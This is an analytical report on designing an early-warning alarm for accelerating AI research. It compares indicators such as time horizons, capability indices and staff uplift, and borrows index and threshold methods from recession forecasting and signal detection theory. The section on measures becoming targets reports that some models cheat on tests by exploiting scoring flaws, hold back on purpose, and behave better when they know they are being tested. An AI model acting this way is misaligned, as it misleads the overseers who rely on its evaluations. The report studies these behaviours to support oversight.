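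The time horizon may not reflect real research. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons projected from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For the same models and an 80% chance of success, the projected horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of this gap may arise because METR times most of its tasks by successful human attempts. Those tasks are therefore known to be possible, whereas some real research tasks are impossible or too vague for anyone to complete. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the projections imply. This is a more serious problem for using the time horizon as a leading indicator, because an alarm depends on changes, and a constant gap would matter little.

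METR has begun to test judgement as well. In one of its new tasks, models designed evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Because models still do so badly on this test, it can still measure large improvements. A sharp improvement would be better evidence that full automation is near than another doubling of the time horizon on software tasks.

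### How a capabilities index works

A capabilities index gets round the saturation of single benchmarks by combining many of them. Epoch AI uses a method from educational testing, where examiners have to compare pupils who sat different papers. It assumes that the score s of model m on benchmark b follows

$$s_{mb} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b(C_m - D_b)}}$$

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A computer then finds the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the known scores at once. The values of C, put on a convenient scale, are the index. Two models that never took the same benchmark still get comparable scores, provided that other models took both.

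A model whose capability C equals a benchmark's difficulty D should score 50%. If its capability rises until a(C − D) is 2, its score rises to 88%. A second rise of the same size adds only ten points, bringing the score to 98%. At that level the benchmark barely measures further gains, but the index stays accurate as long as it includes harder benchmarks on which the model gets mid-range scores. If nobody builds those in time, the index becomes noisy.

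The formula depends only on differences between C and D, so adding ten points to every model and every benchmark would not change any predicted score. Changing the size of a point would not matter either, because a speed-up factor is a ratio of two rates. The shape of the curve matters much more, because a different curve could keep every model in the same order but stretch the top of the scale, making a steady trend look like an accelerating one. Benchmark scores are fairly good evidence that one model is better than another, but poor evidence of how much better. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that every existing measure of AI capability has this problem because none has a unit that always stands for the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for temperature. A doubling of pace on one index is therefore weak evidence by itself. The evidence would be stronger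 if measures with quite different scales, such as the time horizon and compute efficiency, sped up at the same time.

An index also misses whatever its benchmarks fail to measure. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Fable and Astra roughly tie at the top of Epoch's index, yet Astra scored 17 points below Fable on these tasks.

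### Compute efficiency and spending

Compute efficiency is the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, and its rate of improvement is the closest thing to a direct measure of software progress. Chan, Padarath and colleagues identify several weaknesses in this measure. An accurate estimate may require a company to train extra models it will never use. The measure also doesn't track the upper limit of performance. For example, the compute needed to score 50% on a benchmark could fall every year while the best possible score stayed at 75%.

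Separating the effects of better algorithms from those of more hardware is also difficult, because some algorithms help more at larger scale. Chan, Padarath and colleagues cite a comparison of the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient when training used $10^{15}$ calculations, and 26 times as efficient with 30 times as much compute. A company that merely trained larger models could therefore appear to be discovering better algorithms at a faster rate. Even so, knowing the rate of efficiency progress would resolve much of the uncertainty in Tadepalli's model, which is a good reason to pay for the extra training runs.

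Spending is much easier to measure. As AI systems take over research, companies will probably spend more on compute relative to staff, so Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose tracking compute as a percentage of all AI research spending. But the percentage also rises when a company just buys more chips. If a company spends $8 billion a year on compute and $2 billion on researchers, compute makes up 80% of the total. Doubling the compute budget to train larger models raises the share to 89% with no change in automation. The percentage could also fail to rise as automation advances. People may become more valuable shortly before full automation, because they do the remaining tasks that limit overall progress. Companies might then pay them more or hire more of them, which would make both the spending share and the headcount falsely reassuring.

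It would help to separate the compute that runs AI research agents from the compute that trains new models. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* post (November 2026) includes a measure of this type, the use of agents relative to the cost of human labour. Udinmwen reports that some researchers there have agent bills of up to $23,000 a day. A large bill does not prove that the agents achieved anything, but a company is unlikely to keep paying for work it does not find useful.

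### When a measure becomes a target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. At present, AI companies mostly have reasons to report high figures, which impress customers and recruits. If a high figure could trigger a pause or an inspection, they would have reasons to report low ones. A company could require an employee to approve each step of an agent's work, which would lower the share of work done with only high-level supervision while barely slowing the agent. It could also keep its strongest model out of the tests. Anthropic does not reward staff for how many lines of code they write, which makes its code figures more trustworthy, but nobody has yet attached serious consequences to those figures.

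The models are a second source of distortion. Some cheat on tests, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, which raises the reading and could cause a false alarm. METR uses software and human reviewers to check for cheating before it publishes a time horizon. Deliberate underperformance is more dangerous because it could keep the alarm from going off during a real acceleration. METR reports that AI systems typically know when they are being tested and behave better as a result, and warns that capable models may also hold back on tests of ability. It has improved its automated monitors for catching this, but they can't prove that a model did its best.

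Records of real work offer some protection against models that hold back in tests. A model that also held back in its daily research would slow that research down, so the records would still be a fair guide to the current pace. They would not show how much faster the model could go if it stopped holding back, so an alarm should use both tests and work records. It should also treat much better performance at work than in tests as a warning in itself.

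Companies hold most of those records. Before METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Tests of public models are no substitute because, as Mowshowitz argues, the recent acceleration at Anthropic is clear only when the data include unreleased models. Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. Totals would protect trade secrets but could hide rapid acceleration at a single company, so whoever runs the alarm should see each company's figures.

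## Combining indicators into one index

Recession forecasters also work with imperfect indicators. The Conference Board's *Business Cycle Indicators Handbook* sets six criteria for a good indicator, and no single series fully meets them. The usual remedy is a composite index, one number formed from several indicators by a fixed rule. Combining indicators cancels some of the noise in each. It also makes the forecast less dependent on any one indicator, which helps because recessions have different causes and an indicator that predicted the last recession may miss the next.

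The best-known combined index is the Leading Economic Index for the United States, published by the Conference Board, a business research organisation. An alarm for AI could copy its method, but it might also give false alarms, as the index did when it began signalling a recession in 2022 that did not come.

### How the Leading Economic Index works

The index's ten components are weekly hours in manufacturing, new claims for unemployment insurance, three measures of new orders to manufacturers, building permits, share prices, a credit index, the gap between long and short interest rates, and consumer expectations. The Conference Board's *Calculating the Composite Indexes* explains how the Board combines them each month.

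It begins with the change in each component since the month before. For most components this is a percentage, calculated with a symmetric formula:

$$x_t = 200\,\frac{X_t - X_{t-1}}{X_t + X_{t-1}}$$

If building permits rise from 100 to 110 and then fall back to 100, the formula gives +9.5% and −9.5%, which cancel. Ordinary percentages would give +10% and −9.1%, and the index would drift upwards even though permits were back where they started. The interest-rate gap and some survey results enter the index as levels instead of changes.

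The next step stops the most volatile components from dominating. The Conference Board measures the standard deviation v of each component's monthly changes and gives the component a weight r that is inversely proportional to it:

$$r_x = \frac{1/v_x}{\sum_y 1/v_y}$$

Suppose an index has two components, factory hours with a standard deviation of 0.5% and building permits with a standard deviation of 5%. The inverses are 2 and 0.2, which scale to weights of 0.91 for hours and 0.09 for permits. A typical monthly movement in either component shifts the index by the same amount, about 0.45 points.

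The sum of the weighted changes is the index's growth for the month. The Conference Board adds a small constant to this growth so that the index has the same long-run trend as its index of coincident indicators. It then chains the monthly growth rates into a level and rescales the level so that 2016 averages 100. Data for some components arrive late, so it estimates the missing values statistically and revises them later. Once a year it updates the weights and recomputes the whole history.

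The index often falls for a month or two in good times, so turning it into an alarm still requires a rule. Under one old rule of thumb, three consecutive monthly falls were a recession warning. Outside recessions, the index had 13 such runs between 1959 and 1999. Seven began within the year before a recession and two began just as one started, but four were not near a recession. Requiring four consecutive falls removed two of the false alarms and several of the correct ones.

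The Conference Board's current rule for signaling a recession is based on duration, depth and diffusion. The index's annualized growth over the past six months covers both duration and depth. Diffusion is the percentage of components that are rising, with a component that barely moves counted as half. The Conference Board's *How to Compute Diffusion Indexes* gives the example of July 1997, when seven components rose, two fell and one was flat, for a one-month reading of 75. The rule signals a recession when six-month diffusion is at or below 50 and the growth rate is below −4.3% (Conference Board, 2026).

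An earlier version of the rule, applied to data up to 2000, caught all six recessions since 1959, with one clear false alarm and two borderline ones. The warnings came five and a half months ahead on average, but the lead ranged from zero to twelve months. The two shortest leads were for the recessions of 1981 and 1990, which also surprised almost every forecaster.

### Scales, weights and offsets

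The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (OECD and European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2008) covers such choices more generally. Three of these choices matter most for an AI index.

Indicators measured in hours, percentages and points need a common scale before they can be added. Ranking the readings discards the size of each change, which an acceleration alarm has to detect. Another method sets the lowest reading on record to 0 and the highest to 1, but AI indicators reach new highs every few months, and each new high would lower the scaled values of earlier readings. The z-score is probably the most suitable method. It is the number of standard deviations by which a reading exceeds the indicator's average, or its trend if the indicator normally rises. Calculating it requires a history long enough to show normal variation; the Leading Economic Index goes back to 1959, but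 Anthropic's figures for research done with only high-level supervision start in March 2026.

Weights can be equal, or come from statistics or expert judgement. Weighting by inverse volatility gives steadier indicators more weight regardless of how well they predict anything, so it could favour the wrong AI indicators. Suppose the AI-written share of code is close to its ceiling and varies by half a point a month, while the share of research done with only high-level supervision varies by five points. The Conference Board's inverse-volatility formula, applied to these recent changes, would give the code share ten times the weight. Equal weights on a few carefully chosen indicators would be safer until there is evidence for a better method.

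The third choice is whether a strong component may offset a weak one. The handbook compares two countries that score 21, 1, 1, 1 and 6, 6, 6, 6 on four indicators. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6. The geometric mean, which multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, is lower when scores are uneven, so it gives 2.1 for the first country and 6 for the second. A stricter rule can set a minimum for each indicator and allow no offsetting.

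The Conference Board mixes these approaches. In its index, a surge in share prices can offset falling orders, but even a very deep fall in the index cannot make up for a lack of breadth. An AI alarm could similarly let several rough measures of the pace of progress offset one another, since each may err in a different direction. But fast progress should not make up for weak evidence that AI is causing it, since a company can also speed up by buying chips.

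### A false alarm and a miss

The Leading Economic Index seemed to give a very strong signal in late 2022, when its six-month growth rate reached −6.3%, against a threshold of −4.0% at the time. The Conference Board wrote that so large a drop could not be a fluke. In November the Conference Board (2022) called the economy "possibly in a recession" and forecast that a recession would probably start around the end of the year and last until mid-2023. By July 2023, according to GlobeSt's *Are Recession Leading Indicators Right* (2023), it had moved the forecast to between the third quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2024.

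The recession never came, and the economy grew at an annual rate of about 5% in that third quarter. According to the Conference Board's *About the Leading Economic Index and the Coincident Economic Index* (2024), the signal ended with the data for January 2024 because six of the index's ten components had risen, so its fall was no longer broad enough for an alarm. The fall was still deep enough, at 3.0% in six months, or about 5.9% at an annual rate.

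One explanation is that the components overlapped. The investment research firm NDR, quoted in Business Insider, counted five components related to goods and three to finance, in an economy that is about 85% services. Only unemployment claims captured services. After the pandemic, spending shifted from goods back to services, so the goods components fell together while the rest of the economy grew. Haver Analytics makes a similar criticism of the three series for manufacturers' orders. The diffusion test was meant to screen out weakness confined to one sector, but it counts components, so a decline in one sector can look widespread if half the components measure that sector.

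The false alarm seems to have affected how the Conference Board read its own rule. When the signal returned in September 2024, the Conference Board (2024) added that the economy "may only slow ahead". The signal was off again two months later. In the summer of 2025 it was on for a third consecutive month, and the Conference Board (2025) said it did not forecast a recession. This time the Board was right, and the economy grew 2.1% that year. But the signal was no longer working as an automatic trigger, since the Board had overruled it.

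Testing an index on past data can make it look better than it was. In 2012 the Conference Board replaced three of the ten components of its Leading Economic Index and adjusted a fourth. It expected the new version to predict better because it performed better on data since 1990, "especially before and during the 2008-2009 recession". But it had chosen those components after seeing that recession. The new version's first long test with a conventional downturn in prospect came in 2022. Such changes are often justified, since economies change and better data appear, but a better record on past data is not evidence that the revised index can predict future recessions.

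In *Forecasting Output With the Composite Leading Index*, Diebold and Rudebusch (1991) tested the index using only the figures that had been published by the date of each forecast. It forecast industrial production much worse than it had seemed to in earlier studies, which used revised data. An AI index would face the same problem whenever someone adds harder tasks to a benchmark or re-estimates old models' scores, so its operator should keep a dated copy of every reading as it first appeared.

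More sophisticated statistics do not solve this. In the late 1980s the economists James Stock and Mark Watson built an experimental index that turned seven indicators into a probability that the economy would be in recession six months later. They had screened many candidates for how well they predicted past downturns, and the resulting set relied heavily on interest rates. The index gave little warning of the recession that began in the summer of 1990. In *A Procedure for Predicting Recessions With Leading Indicators* (1993), Stock and Watson concluded that the main fault was the choice of indicators, since the financial ones did not behave as they had before earlier recessions. Stock and Watson had data from several recessions, but there is no data from past intelligence explosions, so the choice of AI indicators has to rest mainly on theory.

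### How much staff uplift doubles overall progress

A z-score shows how unusual a reading is, but not how much it matters. Judging that requires converting each indicator into its effect on the overall pace of AI progress. This conversion is especially important for staff uplift because companies already collect uplift figures, and published estimates of the uplift needed to double the pace vary from about 5 to about 40.

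Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives the most explicit calculation. If staff work L times faster and the compute for experiments stays the same, research on algorithms speeds up by a factor of about $L^{0.55}$. The exponent is below 1 because faster researchers still have to wait for experiments. Better algorithms account for about two thirds of AI progress and larger training runs for the rest, which staff uplift does not change. Hence

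$$\text{overall speed-up} = \tfrac{2}{3}L^{0.55} + \tfrac{1}{3}$$

For this to equal 2, $L^{0.55}$ must be 2.5, so L must be about 5.3. Doubling only the software part of progress would take an uplift of about 3.5, so anyone setting an alarm has to specify which pace it refers to.

Redwood Research reports that the timelines model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implies that a doubling would need an uplift of about 8. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, puts the figure at about 10. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that a doubling would need uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe". Its staff had reported an uplift of 4, so Redwood Research interprets this as about 40.

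The next table shows how much the choice matters. It uses Redwood Research's formula, with the exponent adjusted so that each answer produces a doubling. The uplift of 4 is the staff's figure from March 2026, and 12 is their highest figure from October.

| Source of the answer | Uplift that doubles overall progress | Overall speed-up at an uplift of 4 | Overall speed-up at an uplift of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
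| Redwood Research | 5.3 | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| AI Futures model | 8 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Cotra | 10 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | 40 | 1.3 | 1.6 |

With an alarm set at a doubling of overall progress, an uplift of 12 would set it off under three of the four answers.

Much of the gap comes from the exponent, which measures how far extra labour can make up for a lack of compute. Redwood Research considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. A doubling takes an uplift of 3.7 at an exponent of 0.7 and 21 at 0.3. The AI Futures answer corresponds to an exponent of about 0.44. For a doubling to take an uplift of 40, the exponent would have to be about 0.25, or experiments would have to become a bottleneck that no amount of labour could relieve. Anthropic may have had such a model in mind, but it did not publish one with the statement.

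Cotra's answer is higher than Redwood Research's mainly because it concerns a later moment. Cotra gives labour and compute equal weight, with an exponent of 0.5, so the uplift has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms. A speed-up of 2 to 3 therefore needs an uplift of 4 to 9, which agrees with Redwood Research. But faster research also uses up the easy discoveries faster, so uplift has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra roughly guesses that the required uplift reaches about 10 after several months of accelerated progress. Redwood Research deliberately leaves this effect out. An alarm that converts uplift into pace would therefore need a higher uplift threshold for the same pace as an acceleration continues.

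People also mean different things by uplift. In the formula, an uplift of 4 is as useful as having every employee do everything four times faster, including thinking and meetings. Having four times as many employees would help much less, because they would get in each other's way. An engineer who reports an uplift of 4 may mean only that this week's work, some of it optional, would have taken four times as long without AI. In the spring, Redwood Research's best guess was that Anthropic's true uplift was about 1.55 when the survey figure was 4. With an uplift of 1.55, Redwood's formula gives an overall speed-up of only 1.2. The definition of uplift matters about as much as the choice of exponent. If Anthropic also thought the true uplift was well below 4, ten times that figure would be well below 40.

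METR's later estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled is evidence against 40 as the uplift needed for a doubling. If 40 were right, even the staff who estimated their uplift at 12 would have to be underestimating it at least threefold, and people usually overestimate such gains. A figure between 5 and 10 fits better, though it rests on one company and one disputed measurement. An alarm could call for a closer look when uplift reaches 5, and treat uplift as evidence that the pace has doubled only once it reaches 10.

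### Four indicators in one number

An invented example shows how much a composite index depends on the correlation between its components. Suppose an AI company reports four indicators each month. This month, the share of research done with only high-level supervision and the staff uplift from a survey are each 2.0 standard deviations above trend, compute efficiency is 0.5 above, and the capabilities index is 0.5 below. With equal weights, the average is 1.0 standard deviation above trend.

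Whether 1.0 is remarkable depends on how much the average normally varies. If n indicators each have a standard deviation of 1 and every pair has correlation ρ, the standard deviation of their average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}}$$

When four independent indicators are each scaled to a standard deviation of 1, their average has a standard deviation of 0.5, so an average of 1.0 is 2.0 standard deviations above the mean. If the monthly readings follow a normal distribution, chance alone produces an average this high about once in 44 months. If each pair of indicators has a correlation of 0.6, the standard deviation of the average rises to 0.84. The same average is then only 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, which happens by chance about once in nine months.

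The four indicators then contain about as much independent information as 1.4 indicators would. Adding more of the same type barely helps, since an average of 1.0 across even a thousand indicators would be a signal of only 1.3 sigma. Correlations this high are plausible for AI, because one new model can raise several indicators in the same month. They are also hard to estimate. If two years of monthly data give a correlation of 0.6, the true value could be from about 0.26 to 0.81, which would put the signal from the four indicators between 1.5 and 1.1 sigma.

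The average also hides the fact that both measures of automation are high while the two measures of pace average zero. Four readings of 1.0 would have produced the same index. Automation may be starting to speed up research before the measures of pace show it, or AI may be doing more of the work without making progress any faster. An alarm should treat this pattern differently from a modest rise in all four indicators.

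The Conference Board avoids part of this problem by keeping leading, coincident and lagging indicators in separate indexes. If the AI company did the same, its leading index would average 2.0 and its coincident index would show nothing unusual. With a correlation of 0.6 between the leading index's two components, an average of 2.0 is a 2.2-sigma signal. That is a fairly clear early warning, compared with 1.2 sigma when all four indicators are combined.

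### A single index or a panel

The alternative is to publish the indicators side by side as a panel and leave the judgement to people. The Conference Board tends to favour this approach in its handbook, where it calls it imprudent to forecast recessions with a simple, inflexible rule and advises reading all the useful indicators as a group. The committee that dates US recessions also works this way. A panel would have shown the split between automation and pace at a glance, and new indicators can be added to it without recalculating past values.

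But judgement did not prevent the false alarm of 2022. In January 2023, the Conference Board (2023) noted that employment and incomes remained robust but still forecast a downturn. A panel also lets people choose the evidence that suits them. If four independent indicators each have a threshold of two standard deviations, at least one will exceed it by chance about once in 11 months, compared with once in 44 for a single index with the same threshold. Anyone who wants a pause can cite that indicator, while a company that wants to continue can cite the other three. A fixed index is harder to dispute, and outsiders can check its record.

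For AI, it would probably be best to have two indexes, one for automation and one for pace, each with only a few components and with every component published beside them. Indicators that measure nearly the same thing should share one weight. The operator would fix the formulas in advance and, when overruling a signal, publish the reasons the same day. Staff uplift belongs in the automation index, with its conversion to overall progress shown as a range. Evidence of pace and evidence that AI is the cause should each pass a minimum before anyone declares an AI-driven acceleration. A high automation index alone would still justify an early warning.

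## Setting the threshold with signal detection theory

How high an index has to rise before it justifies a warning depends on how well it separates dangerous periods from ordinary ones, how probable the event was to begin with, and how the harm of a miss compares with that of a false alarm. Signal detection theory combines these factors into one rule. Peterson, Birdsall and Fox published the rule in 1954 for electronic signals, and a 1966 textbook by the psychologists David Green and John Swets made the theory standard in the study of perception. Swets, Dawes and Monahan argue in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (2000) that the theory suits any yes-or-no decision that people make repeatedly on ambiguous evidence, from diagnosing cancer to issuing storm warnings.

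### Two overlapping distributions

Swets and colleagues use glaucoma, an eye disease that usually raises the pressure in the eye, to illustrate the problem. In their example, the pressure in normal eyes ranges from 0 to 40 and in diseased eyes from 10 to 50. A reading between 10 and 40 could come from a normal or a diseased eye, so any threshold in that range will misclassify some eyes. If doctors diagnose glaucoma at 30 and above, the hit rate is the share of diseased eyes that reach 30, and the false alarm rate is the share of normal eyes that do. Lowering the threshold increases both rates.

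For an AI alarm, the cases are months instead of eyes. A month counts as dangerous if an intelligence explosion begins within the following year, and as quiet otherwise. Suppose that the index averages 0 in quiet months with a standard deviation of 1, that it averages more in dangerous months with the same standard deviation, and that both sets of readings follow a normal distribution. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is the sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d prime"). It follows from the hit rate H and the false alarm rate F:

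$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here z(p) is the point below which a share p of the standard normal distribution lies, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.8) is 0.84.

The threshold, which psychologists call the criterion, is separate from sensitivity, the ability to tell signal from noise. In an example of breast cancer screening, Swets and colleagues give a strict threshold with a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 20%, and a lenient one with rates of 95% and 50%. Sensitivity, measured by d′, is practically the same in both cases (1.68 and 1.64). A radiologist using the lenient threshold is therefore quicker to suspect cancer but practically no better at reading the images, which is hard to tell from the hit and false alarm rates by eye.

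The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold. It starts at the bottom left, where the alarm never sounds, and rises to the top right, where it always does. An uninformative index gives a straight diagonal, and a better index gives a curve that bulges further towards the top left.

The area under the curve, a common measure of accuracy, is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous month has a higher reading than a randomly chosen quiet one. With the normal distributions assumed here, a d′ of 1.5 gives an area of 0.86. For comparison, general radiologists in one study reviewed by Swets and colleagues had an area of 0.81 when they judged mammograms unaided, and 0.87 when they used a checklist and a statistical estimate.

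People who have no agreed threshold may choose very different ones. In the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases and had technicians inspect them for cracks like those that form in aircraft wings. The technicians' false alarm rates ranged from zero to almost 100%. Working from the same specimens, some technicians would in effect have grounded every plane and others almost none. A panel of experts who judge AI indicators without an agreed threshold could easily disagree as widely.

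### Deriving the best cut-off

The likelihood ratio, L, is how many times more often a given reading occurs in dangerous months than in quiet ones. For two normal distributions with the same spread,

$$L(x) = e^{d'x - d'^2/2}$$

With a d′ of 1.5, a reading of 2.2 has a likelihood ratio, L, of 8.8. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of the event after the reading are L times the odds before it. If the base rate (the probability before anyone looks at the index) is 10%, the odds start at 1 to 9, and the reading raises the probability to 49%. If the base rate is 2%, the same reading raises it only to 15%.

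Sounding the alarm costs something if no event is coming, and staying silent costs something if one is. The alarm is therefore worth raising when

$$P(\text{event} \mid x)\times C_{\text{miss}} > P(\text{no event} \mid x)\times C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

Writing p for the base rate and applying Bayes' theorem turns this into a rule about the likelihood ratio:

$$L(x) > \frac{1-p}{p}\times\frac{C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{miss}}}$$

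The cost of a false alarm is the extra harm it does compared with a correct rejection, and the cost of a miss is the extra harm it does compared with a hit. If an alarm would come too late for anyone to act on it, a hit is as bad as a miss, so the cost of a miss is close to zero and there is little point in having the alarm. Different responses to the same explosion can therefore need different thresholds. The cost of a miss is very high for a company that can pause within days, but for a programme that takes two years, an alarm that comes eight months ahead may prevent little of the harm.

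The next table applies the rule to an index with a d′ of 1.5 and a base rate of 10%.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Alarm when L exceeds | Alarm when the index exceeds | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.21 | 24% | 1.3% | 66% |
| 5 | 1.8 | 1.14 | 64% | 13% | 36% |
| 20 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 90% | 41% | 19% |

Precision is the share of alarms that are right. In the middle row, 1,000 readings would include 100 from dangerous months and 900 from quiet ones. The alarm would sound in 64 of the dangerous months and 114 of the quiet ones, so 64 of 178 alarms would be right.

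In the bottom row, four out of five alarms are false, yet no other threshold would do less harm on average, so low precision alone does not show that an alarm is badly set. If a missed dangerous month and a false alarm are equally harmful, the best threshold misses three quarters of dangerous months, because the event is rare enough that a moderately high reading is usually a fluke.

The rule can also be stated in terms of probability. If a miss is k times as bad as a false alarm, the alarm should sound whenever the probability of the event exceeds 1/(1 + k). This threshold is 50% when the two errors are equally bad, 17% when a miss is five times as bad, and about 5% when it is twenty times as bad.

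Without an index, the only choices are to act every month or never. At a base rate of 10%, acting every month is better once a miss is more than nine times as harmful as a false alarm. Beyond that point, the index is useful mainly for showing when it is safe not to act. If a miss is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, following the index reduces expected harm by 36% compared with acting every month. If it is 100 times as harmful, the reduction is only 9%. So if the burden of a precaution is very small compared with the harm it could prevent, governments and companies should take it now, without waiting for an alarm.

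### Rare events and monthly readings

The base rate has a large effect on precision. Suppose the same index is used with the alarm at its middle setting, so the hit rate stays at 64% and the false alarm rate at 13%. Precision is 36% when the base rate is 10%, but it rises to 68% if the base rate is 30% and falls to 5% if the base rate is 1%.

Swets and colleagues describe this problem in HIV testing. Companies set the tests' thresholds when laboratories used them to screen donated blood, and left the thresholds unchanged when doctors began using the tests to diagnose people. Infection rates in the groups tested ranged from 30 per 100,000 among low-risk blood donors to 45,000 per 100,000 among visitors to methadone clinics. If the costs are the same for everyone, the best threshold for the likelihood ratio ranges from about 3,000 for the low-risk donors to nearly 1 for the clinic visitors.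 About 0.3% of company employees had the virus, and an employee who tested positive on both a screening test and a confirmatory test had only a 13% chance of being infected.

The base rate also has to match the period the alarm covers. A 10% chance that an explosion begins within a year is only about a 0.9% chance within a given month. If the alarm had to warn of an explosion within a month instead of within a year, its precision at the middle setting would fall from 36% to about 4%.

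Each monthly reading is also another chance for a false alarm. The next table shows how these chances add up over a year in which no explosion is approaching, if the errors in different months are independent.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | False alarms in a quiet year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 15% |
| 5 | 1.5 | 80% |
| 20 | 5.0 | Over 99% |

A government that received three false alarms every two years would probably start ignoring the alarms, even though a false alarm rate of 13% sounds tolerable for a single decision.

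Hits also accumulate over time. At the strictest setting, the alarm sounds in only 24% of dangerous months, but it has an 80% chance of sounding at least once in the first six, again if the errors are independent. A monthly alarm can therefore use a stricter threshold than the formula gives for a single decision. How much stricter depends on how long errors last. A faulty benchmark that hides an acceleration in March will probably still hide it in April, and if every error lasted all year, twelve readings would be no better than one. Lasting errors would also group false alarms into fewer but longer episodes.

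### Rules from financial crises

Economists who build early warnings of financial crises have used several rules for setting thresholds, and these rules can give very different thresholds for the same index.

The first widely used rule comes from Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart (1998), in *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises*. Their system monitors indicators such as exports and share prices, and treats an extreme reading as a signal that a currency crisis may follow within 24 months. As Edison (2000) explains in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?*, the system sets each threshold by testing a range of values and keeping the one with the lowest noise-to-signal ratio, which is the false alarm rate divided by the hit rate. An indicator that signals at random has a ratio of 1.

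This ratio usually keeps falling as the threshold gets stricter, so the rule favours an alarm that almost never sounds. For the index with a d′ of 1.5, the ratio is 0.46 at the most lenient of the three thresholds in the worked example, 0.20 at the middle one and 0.06 at the strictest. With the threshold set at an index reading of 3, it is 0.02, but the alarm misses 93% of dangerous months.

Edison kept the threshold from becoming too strict by searching only among values that would signal in 10% to 20% of all months. For a large majority of the indicators, the search ended at the strictest value allowed, so the 10% limit effectively set the threshold. Signaling in so few months also caps the hit rate. A country with four crises in 25 years has up to 96 months in which a signal would be correct, but an indicator that signals in 10% of the 300 months can give at most 30 correct signals.

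The ratio can also be misleading when comparing indicators. In Edison's larger sample of 28 countries, the real exchange rate (the exchange rate adjusted for prices) had the best noise-to-signal ratio but ranked fifteenth by the share of crises it signalled at least once. It gave many correct signals before some crises and none before many others.

Alessi and Detken (2009), in *'Real Time' Early Warning Indicators for Costly Asset Price Boom/Bust Cycles*, replaced the ratio with a loss function that includes the policymaker's preferences:

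$$\text{Loss} = \theta\,(1-H) + (1-\theta)\,F$$

The parameter θ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on missing an event. A policymaker can limit the loss to θ by never sounding the alarm, or to 1 − θ by always sounding it. The indicator's usefulness is how far it reduces the loss below the smaller of these two. Requiring positive usefulness is a much tougher test than requiring a noise-to-signal ratio below 1. In data from 18 countries, the best indicators passed it only when the policymaker weighed misses and false alarms fairly evenly.

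Alessi and Detken believed that central bankers usually have a θ below 0.5, meaning that they fear false alarms more than missed booms. If a central bank misses a boom, it can cut interest rates after the crash, but if it ends a boom because of a false alarm, the public will blame it. The worry about blame carries over rather well to an intelligence explosion, but the reassurance about acting afterwards carries over badly, since there may be no equivalent of cutting interest rates.

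This loss function has no base rate in it. It weighs the share of dangerous months that the alarm misses against the share of quiet months in which it sounds, even if quiet months are nine times as common. Sarlin (2013), in *On policymakers' loss function and the evaluation of early warning systems*, added the base rate. With μ as the weight on a single missed month, the loss becomes

$$\text{Loss} = \mu\,p\,(1-H) + (1-\mu)(1-p)\,F$$

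The signal detection threshold with a cost ratio of μ/(1 − μ) minimises this loss. "Equal weights" therefore means very different things in the two functions, as the next table shows for a d′ of 1.5 and a base rate of 10%.

| Rule | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Cost of a miss that would justify it, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest noise-to-signal ratio, no limit | Near 0% | Near 0% | Near 0 |
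| Lowest noise-to-signal ratio, signalling in at least 10% of months | 47% | 5.9% | 2.6 |
| Alessi and Detken, θ = 0.5 | 77% | 23% | 9 |
| Sarlin, μ = 0.5 | 24% | 1.3% | 1 |

If a committee agreed to treat misses and false alarms equally, and then adopted Alessi and Detken's function with θ at 0.5, it would unknowingly be treating each missed month as nine times as bad as a false alarm. That weighting might still be sensible.

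Alessi and Detken (2014) objected in a published reply to Sarlin that thresholds based on his function are not robust to small changes in the preference parameter, and that the function is hard to use for policy. The example supports their objection. Raising μ from 0.90 to 0.95 raises the false alarm rate from 23% to 40%, while raising θ from 0.50 to 0.55 raises it only from 23% to 27%. But much of the difference comes from how μ measures preferences, since the step from 0.90 to 0.95 more than doubles the cost ratio, from 9 to 19. Asking policymakers directly how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss would make the size of that step obvious. Leaving out the base rate makes the function easier to use by hiding an assumption.

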